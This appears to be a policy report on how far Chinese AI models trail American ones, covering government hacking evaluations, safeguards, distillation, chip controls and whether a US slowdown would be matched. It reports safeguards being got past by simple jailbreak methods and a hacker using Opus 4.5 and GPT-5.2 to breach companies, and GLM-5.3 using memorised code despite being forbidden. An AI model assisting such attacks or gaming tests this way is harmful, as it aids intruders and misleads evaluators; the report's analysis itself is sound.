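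Another choice is whether to count unreleased models. CAISI's May comparison covered only public models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. An American developer's lead may be longer than such comparisons suggest, unless Chinese developers are also holding back better models. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

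All of these figures give the age of the American model that a Chinese one has matched. They are a good guide to how long China needs to match the newest American model only if progress is steady, and in the spring of 2026 it was not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. AISI therefore warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

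### The hacking tests of summer 2026

AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

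The seven-month estimate comes from simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because there are only a few such networks in its tests.

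CAISI got a very similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a gap of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of six months. The scores below are percentages from that assessment.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
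| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (difficult science problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Mythos Preview was about two months older than GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Models close in age can therefore differ greatly in ability when the leader has just improved sharply.

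Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious outcome is being able to run any code on the target, which the best American models achieved for 20 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

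Kimi K3 did better at attacking a network. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times with Kimi K3 would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts might alert someone at a real company, but the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

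### Claims that Chinese models had matched Mythos

In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models in tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. The tests covered investigating attacks and finding software flaws. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 far behind in building working attacks from flaws, the area where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance.

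Epoch AI makes the same distinction. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security company Aisle claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it, but there is other evidence that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was modest. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used other AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

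The same claim was made in August about Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu considered the model capable enough at hacking to delay releasing its weights by two weeks. Zhipu's best evidence of parity was CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Mythos 5 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of an old flaw and must make the program crash. Epoch AI had judged in June that the test was essentially too easy for the best models, so nearly equal scores reveal little about which is stronger. Zhipu also published results for ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

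GLM-5.3 was still a big improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. If it never completed the other ten, its average success rate was at most 23%. Epoch AI lists rates on Irregular's test of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, although Irregular may have changed the scenarios since.

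Irregular also found that memorisation may inflate some of the scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a separate test in which the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, because a model that has memorised the original program can spot what has changed. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models use memorised code too, so a test built from public software can overestimate how well any model, Chinese or not, would do on unfamiliar code.

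The best-supported claim that a foreign model has matched Mythos is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI compared the two models on three new simulated networks, each harder in some way than an unprotected network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

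| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company with basic protection, attacked from inside | 3 full successes in 10, reaching step 20 of 23 on average | 2 full successes in 10, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: a better-protected version, attacked from outside | 1 full success in 10 | No full success in 10, with a best attempt of step 21 |
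| Zero Energy: no known weaknesses | No success in 12 | No success in 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5, or even as good. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40% and Kimi's were 20%, Kimi would still do at least as well in about 22% of comparisons of ten attempts each. The two models made similar progress on average, which makes such a large difference less likely. AISI did not test how well the models develop attacks on individual flaws, where earlier Chinese models had been weakest.

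Mythos 5 was also no longer the best American model. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers had repeated the spring's jump in this kind of hacking. The model came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is consistent with AISI's earlier estimate of the gap.

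### The safeguards of Chinese models

A Chinese model that is less capable than an American one can still be more useful to a criminal if it refuses less. In the capability tests, the institutes removed many of the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do. The public gets the American models with safeguards, but anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model without them.

Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 some protection. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used public methods of getting round refusals. It was also harder to hijack than other open-weight models CAISI had tested, though easier to hijack than American ones. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint test.

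Later models were no better safeguarded. Anthropic found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its tests, and that the same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter controls on Chinese developers, so its comparison deserves some suspicion. But Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack scenarios, and AISI found the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

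American safeguards have failed too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of limited skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker's requests resembled legitimate security testing, and a model often cannot distinguish the two. However, an American company that discovers such a customer can close the account and improve its filters, while nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

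AISI paid about $42 for each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro. If failed attempts cost the same, each success on the easiest of the three networks cost about $140 including the failures, which would hardly deter a criminal gang.

### Biology and automated AI research

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking tests. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers biology, but mainly tests whether the model will answer sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show that GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker than those of the American models, but not how much the answers would help a would-be attacker.

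The gap in scientific knowledge appears small. GLM-5.2 scored within about four percentage points of every American model in the table on graduate-level science questions, while its ExploitBench score was little more than half of Opus 4.8's. Chinese models may therefore be closer to American ones in biology than in hacking. But making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, which multiple-choice questions do not test. Anthropic struggled to judge this danger even in its own models, to which it had far better access.

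The closest evidence these evaluations offer on automated AI research is about programming, and it is mixed. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench but came much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark. Its successor, GLM-5.3, improved quickly. FrontierSWE, an independent test of long software projects, ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. These results are a reason not to assume that Chinese developers are far behind in the skills AI research needs, but writing code well is different from choosing worthwhile experiments.

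The gap between released models is also a poor guide to who will automate AI research first. A company can use its best model for research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A developer also needs enough chips to run many copies of the model and test their ideas. American companies have far more chips, so a Chinese developer with an equally good model could still make slower progress. The gap of four to seven months in hacking may therefore be very different from the gap in automating AI research, which is the one that matters to people whose main fear is recursive self-improvement.

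### Preparation time

AISI says the gap is worth measuring because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a dangerous capability appears in closed models and before it appears in models that anyone can use. This time only helps if defenders can use the closed models first.

Suppose a Chinese developer's open-weight models reach a new hacking ability *L* months after the first American developer's models do. If the American developer gives defenders access immediately, they have *L* months to prepare. If it first pauses training for *d* months and the Chinese developer doesn't slow down, defenders have only *L* − *d* months. With a gap of four to seven months, a three-month pause would leave them one to four months. If the pause also delays the Chinese developer by *s* months, defenders have *L* − *d* + *s* months, so they lose no time if the pause delays both developers equally.

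A developer can avoid this drawback by pausing a model's general release rather than its training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Partners with access to the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after announcing it, Anthropic said that similarly capable models without meaningful safeguards had arrived. The partners' access probably helped. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of the increase may have come from extra spending on the search, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws.

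Defenders also keep the models they already have when training stops. If they have a backlog of known flaws, three months without a stronger frontier model could give them time to repair some. This would help little if a foreign open-weight model with new abilities arrived in the meantime, but it means that *L* − *d* understates what defenders can get done.

A lead of a few months helps more against some dangers than others. Companies can fix a lot of software in that time, although many are slow to install the fixes. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer, so a short lead offers less protection against biological misuse. A developer that wants to pause because it cannot control its own next model still has that reason even if foreign models get better at hacking.

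### Whether holding back a model is pointless

Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" because criminals don't need the best models for ordinary hacking, and open-weight models keep improving and have safeguards that are easy to remove. Uren wants governments to concentrate on better computer security and prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

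Events since Uren wrote in June have supported much of this forecast. By November, anyone could download a model that did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of late 2026 in 2027. Withholding a model permanently can't prevent a hacking ability from spreading if several other developers are about to reach it.

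But Uren's conclusion does not follow for a temporary restriction. When the essay appeared, the best open-weight model scored 21% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards would have given attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere for several more months. Uren recommends better computer security, but that takes time to put in place, and holding back the model was one way to provide that time.

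The argument is sound for abilities that open-weight models already have. In December 2026, an American developer would achieve little by withholding a model only because it could break into networks as easy as Doing Life. Withholding or carefully guarding a model that could break into Zero Energy would achieve more, since no open-weight model had done that in AISI's tests. Foreign progress limits how long each restriction is useful, recently to about four to seven months for hacking. A developer that restricts a model needs to make sure defenders are using those months, and to be ready to drop the restriction once it no longer protects anyone.

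## Whether foreign progress depends on American progress

If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too. The United States could then hold back without a treaty and with little risk of China overtaking it, which would remove much of the usual argument against restraint. *America First*, an essay written just after the AI employees' statement of July 2026, notes that some people say both that China copies American models and that China might overtake America if America slowed down. Both claims can be true only if Chinese developers copy to save time but could advance without copying.

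Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers may stay that close partly by training on the outputs of American models, reusing American methods, using American-designed chips or stealing the models themselves. A pause in training, a delay in public release and better security would each block only some of these channels.

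### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer gives it many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The engineer is cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), for which Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a typical early case, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

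Companies now do this on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thinks the amount he estimates for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

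The US government made its own accusations in an April memo and a September joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu as well as the companies Anthropic had accused. They said the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also said MiniMax had used Claude Code to write its own software, so American models were helping its engineers directly as well as supplying training data.

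The agencies' dates do not all match the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the list may describe the updated versions. Just Security gives older evidence about the original R1, recounting that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

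China's replies have varied in tone. Its embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) pointed to original Chinese research and asked whether American companies used similar techniques. At a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese regulators told US Commerce Department officials that distillation was a standard technique. An American official said the regulators were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

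The two governments disagree less about distillation than these exchanges suggest. It is legal, and the American agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that train models on a competitor's outputs without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict.

### How much of the gap distillation explains

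An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, including engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The security agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "core" of the six companies' strategy. But the amount of copying doesn't show how much it improved the companies' models.

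Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation may let a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power used it four times as efficiently, it would still have the equivalent of only two fifths of its rival's. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

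Copying answers is also less useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Lambert points out that most of the computation in this training goes into generating those attempts, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. Chinese developers therefore need their own chips and training systems for reinforcement learning, and Lambert judges from their published research that their training systems are excellent.

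Kimi K3 is a good test case because the accusations about it are specific. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz calls distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" but "nothing close to the whole story". He cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the first and longest stage of Kimi K3's training left it about eight months behind the frontier, and thinks the later stages were closer partly because of distillation. The model's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, before Fable 5 came out, so Fable's outputs probably shaped only the later stages.

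Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be a sign that its developer distilled American models. American developers block most answers about advanced attacks, so anyone who distils their models gets little material about them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why the model did much worse on ExploitBench than on general tests.

Later Chinese models weaken this explanation, because GLM-5.3 was much better at developing attacks and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Their developers may have found ways around the American safeguards, trained the models in this skill themselves, or benefited from better general programming ability. In any case, blocking the answers did not keep Chinese models far behind for long. This suggests that distillation is one important factor rather than the main one.

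### Cutting off the supply of outputs

A pause in training would not stop distillation, because the models already on sale would stay on sale. Chinese researchers were still using GPT-4o to produce training material for a paper published in February 2026, nearly two years after the model's release. A follower eight months behind would have plenty of better models to learn from until it caught up, and it might then surpass them. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet once outperformed Anthropic's larger Opus model, largely because the company had distilled Opus so well. However, Anthropic had full access to both models, which a foreign rival would not have.

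Delaying a model's public release works sooner, because rivals can't collect its outputs until they can use it. But the developer loses sales, and Lambert doubted in February that any leading company would soon stop selling access to its models. Anthropic has since held back Mythos Preview and reportedly paused the general release of new advanced models. A short interruption does much less to keep outputs from rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards, but if the September advisory is right, Moonshot still obtained plenty of Fable's outputs.

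Better security can make distillation slower and more expensive. The three agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and give suspected copiers less useful answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models may lose their advantage as these defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lambert thinks that distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while anyone can buy access, and that restricting chips would achieve far more.

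### Methods and demonstrations

Developers also learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs and from seeing what a rival's model can do. Epoch AI compares seeing a rival's success to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. By Epoch AI's estimates, one of which is little more than a guess, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

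Developers still need time and computing power to use a method they know works. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished training methods.

Chinese developers also have ideas of their own. A developer cannot learn a new model design from another model's answers, and Kimi K3's design is unusual enough that SemiAnalysis wrote a technical guide to it. One part, Kimi Delta Attention, changes how the model keeps track of earlier text so that long documents take less computation. Moonshot says its changes to the design, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. Brookings describes how Chinese developers also store numbers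 in their models less precisely to get more out of scarce chips. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan called distillation a serious problem but said it could not fully explain Chinese progress, since American researchers recognise many of China's published innovations.

American developers have also adopted several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered, as *America First* notes, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. But Epoch AI credits American companies with most of the largest advances, including reasoning models, so China would probably lose more than America if the exchange stopped.

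If American companies paused training, foreign developers would get no new American demonstrations of what is possible, but they could still use everything already published. Delaying releases would do less to stop them learning from demonstrations than to stop distillation, because an announcement like the one about Mythos Preview is enough to show that something can be done. Tighter security could protect unpublished methods, but it might make it harder for a company to prove that it has slowed down, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's reports already suggest.

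### American-designed chips

China could keep using American chips even if American AI companies learned nothing new. Chinese developers can buy some legally, rent computing power abroad or use smuggled chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but none had arrived by late May. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering, and Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

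There is much less evidence about smuggling. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars China from buying, but an allegation about one company is not evidence of how many chips reach China in total.

If American AI companies paused, Nvidia could keep selling chips abroad, and foreign buyers might find them easier to get if American companies bought fewer. Withholding models and guarding their weights would not limit these sales. Only export controls and their enforcement would, and on 16 November the US government said it would tighten the controls again. They could slow Chinese developers during an American pause even if those developers no longer needed anything from American models. The longer lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 depends on both these controls and stopping distillation.

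Chinese chips limit what the controls can do. They made up more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped within China in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the share of chips shipped doesn't measure how powerful they are, and a model that runs on Chinese chips may still have needed American ones for training. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the gap between the two countries' models shrank while the controls became stricter. That is good evidence that the controls have not stopped China from catching up, but China might have caught up faster without them.

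Lambert describes paid access to a strong model as a way to get more computing power without owning the chips. If Washington's export controls make chips scarce, they therefore make distillation more attractive, and unchecked distillation would weaken those controls.

### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, including those that safeguards block customers from using. For that model, an eight-month gap would close in a day if the thief had enough chips to run it.

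There is little public evidence of such thefts. The September advisory is about distillation. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but trade secrets are not the same as a finished model. The security company Recorded Future (2025) expects China to keep using economic espionage and foreign recruitment to advance in AI. Such theft has probably contributed much less than distillation so far, although a successful theft might stay secret.

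A pause in training could make theft more damaging, because a model stolen at the start of a six-month pause would still match the leader's best model at the end. Delaying a release keeps the model out of customers' hands, but spies could still steal it. Only better security prevents such theft, which is partly why Anthropic delayed its next training run.

### When the leader stops and the follower slows

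Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader stops for six months and a follower starts eight months behind. A month of progress is what either would normally achieve in a month.

| | Follower continues at full speed | Follower continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's progress during the pause | 6 months' worth | 3 months' worth |
| Gap when the leader resumes | 2 months | 5 months |
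| Time the leader could stop before the follower drew level | 8 months | 16 months |

The follower that depends on the leader still closes the gap when the leader stops, because it keeps advancing at half speed. The leader would keep its whole lead only if the follower stopped too. But the follower's dependence lets the leader stop for twice as long before the follower catches up. The rest of the world also benefits, since the follower's more dangerous models arrive three months later than they otherwise would.

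The half-speed case may be too optimistic about the early months. If the follower depends mainly on distillation, it can keep progressing at nearly full speed while better American models are available, and will slow only as it catches up. By then, the leader will have lost most of its lead. The follower may still be unable to overtake the leader, which should reassure people who fear Chinese dominance, but defenders against cyberattacks will have had much less time to prepare.

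A leader can keep its lead by delaying public releases while it continues to train models in-house. *America First* suggests that American companies could coordinate in this way to slow the frontier and stay ahead. But the gap between public models and the most advanced ones would then grow, so rivals would find it harder to see what a company was doing, and the company could still lose control of a system it kept in-house.

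### Measuring dependence

*America First* admits that its argument is speculative and proposes testing it by measuring what proportion of each model released outside the United States is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". If the proportion were high, a slowdown by America alone might work nearly as well as a global one and could begin much sooner.

A developer could measure part of this dependence by training two small models, one with American outputs and one without. Chinese companies have little reason to publish the result, because a large difference would support the accusations against them. Outsiders could compare how quickly Chinese models catch up in skills that American companies sell freely and in skills that they block, such as developing cyberattacks. The hacking tests already provide some of this evidence, though a Chinese company might also catch up more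 slowly in a skill because it cares less about it.

If 40% of a model's improvement came from the outputs of American models, losing those outputs would not necessarily slow its developer's progress by 40%. The developer could use its own models to produce training material instead, though this would take more chips.

Even a rough measurement would help with decisions about a short pause. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and wants to keep at least three months of that lead. It can pause for six months if doing so slows Chinese developers by a sixth. A one-year pause would require a slowdown of about 58%, and a two-year pause about 79%. The evidence on distillation and shared methods makes a slowdown of a sixth plausible, at least once Chinese developers have used up what they can learn from existing models. It gives much less support for a slowdown large enough to cover the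 extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

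## Whether other countries would answer restraint with restraint

During an American slowdown, Chinese developers that rely on American models would lose some speed whether they wanted to or not. They and their government would also have to decide how to respond. They could slow down because they felt less rushed, carry on as before, or speed up to take the lead.

Suppose again that the leader is eight months ahead and stops for six. The speeds are invented.

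| Follower's response | Why it might respond this way | Progress during the pause | Position when the leader resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows to half speed | It was hurrying mainly because the leader was, or it fears the technology too | 3 months' worth | 5 months behind |
| Carries on | Chips, money and customers set its pace, and the leader's plans do not | 6 months' worth | 2 months behind |
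| Speeds up by half | It sees a chance to overtake that may not come again | 9 months' worth | 1 month ahead |

If a leader is *L* months ahead and stops for *d* months, a follower has to move at *L*/*d* times its usual speed to catch up by the end of the pause. With an eight-month lead, the follower would have to go 2.7 times as fast as usual to catch up during a three-month pause, and 1.3 times as fast during a six-month one. During a one-year pause, it could catch up at two thirds of its usual speed. The rival's response therefore matters little in a short pause but a great deal in a long one.

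A developer also can't speed up by a third just by deciding to. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A developer in that position is already going about as fast as its chips allow. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he has an interest in showing that American controls work. The Chinese government could still give one or two developers the chips that many companies now share. It has not made a concerted attempt to do this so far, but a long American pause would give it the time and a reason to try.

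### How China received the September proposal

American developers have never all slowed down together, so nobody has seen how China would respond. The closest evidence is China's reaction to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb Chinese AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

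Both were replying to a proposal in which Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. He also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The angry response shows that Chinese officials object to being held back, but it reveals much less about what they would do if American companies slowed down and asked for nothing in return.

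Chip controls would make a slowdown safe for the United States if China did not slow down too, but they also make the proposal look hostile in China. Chinese commentators predicted in July that more curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times reported. Easing the controls was one of Xi Jinping's main requests at his September summit with Trump, so the United States might get something in return for it. But extra chips would let Chinese developers speed up, so the United States would be wise to release them only once inspectors could see how their owners used them.

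Some Chinese officials express worry about AI. Castillo and Chan quote a recent article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control. Neither official called for a slowdown in these statements, and a government can believe it has AI under control while developing it as fast as possible.

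Other governments also have reasons to distrust a slowdown. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his staff had tried to use American models against the OpenAI agents but were blocked by the models' safeguards, so they used a Chinese open-weight model. People who see open release as protection may not think an American company that withholds a model is showing restraint they should match.

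### Chinese rules and developers' promises

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some ways. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Officials can therefore delay a release. But the assessments are largely about political content, and the rules exempt models that aren't offered to the public in China. The rules don't limit how powerful a model a company may train or use for its own research.

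China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI or use it to make biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and does not oblige developers to stop. The government could impose a halt quickly if it wanted one. In November 2020, for example, regulators blocked a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders want to slow AI, since they also count on it for economic growth.

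In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about risks. The commitments set no point at which a company would stop. Zhipu had promised more in May 2024, when it joined American developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu and several Western signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their thresholds.

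Zhipu's most notable act of restraint was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026. Axios reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, and let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws.

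Zhipu, a Chinese company, accepted that a model can be too good at hacking for immediate release and gave defenders a head start, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview four months earlier. This is some evidence that careful practices spread across borders. But two weeks is a very short head start, since many organisations take longer than that to install a fix. Zhipu also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights once they were public, and later tests showed that the safeguards were easy to get round.

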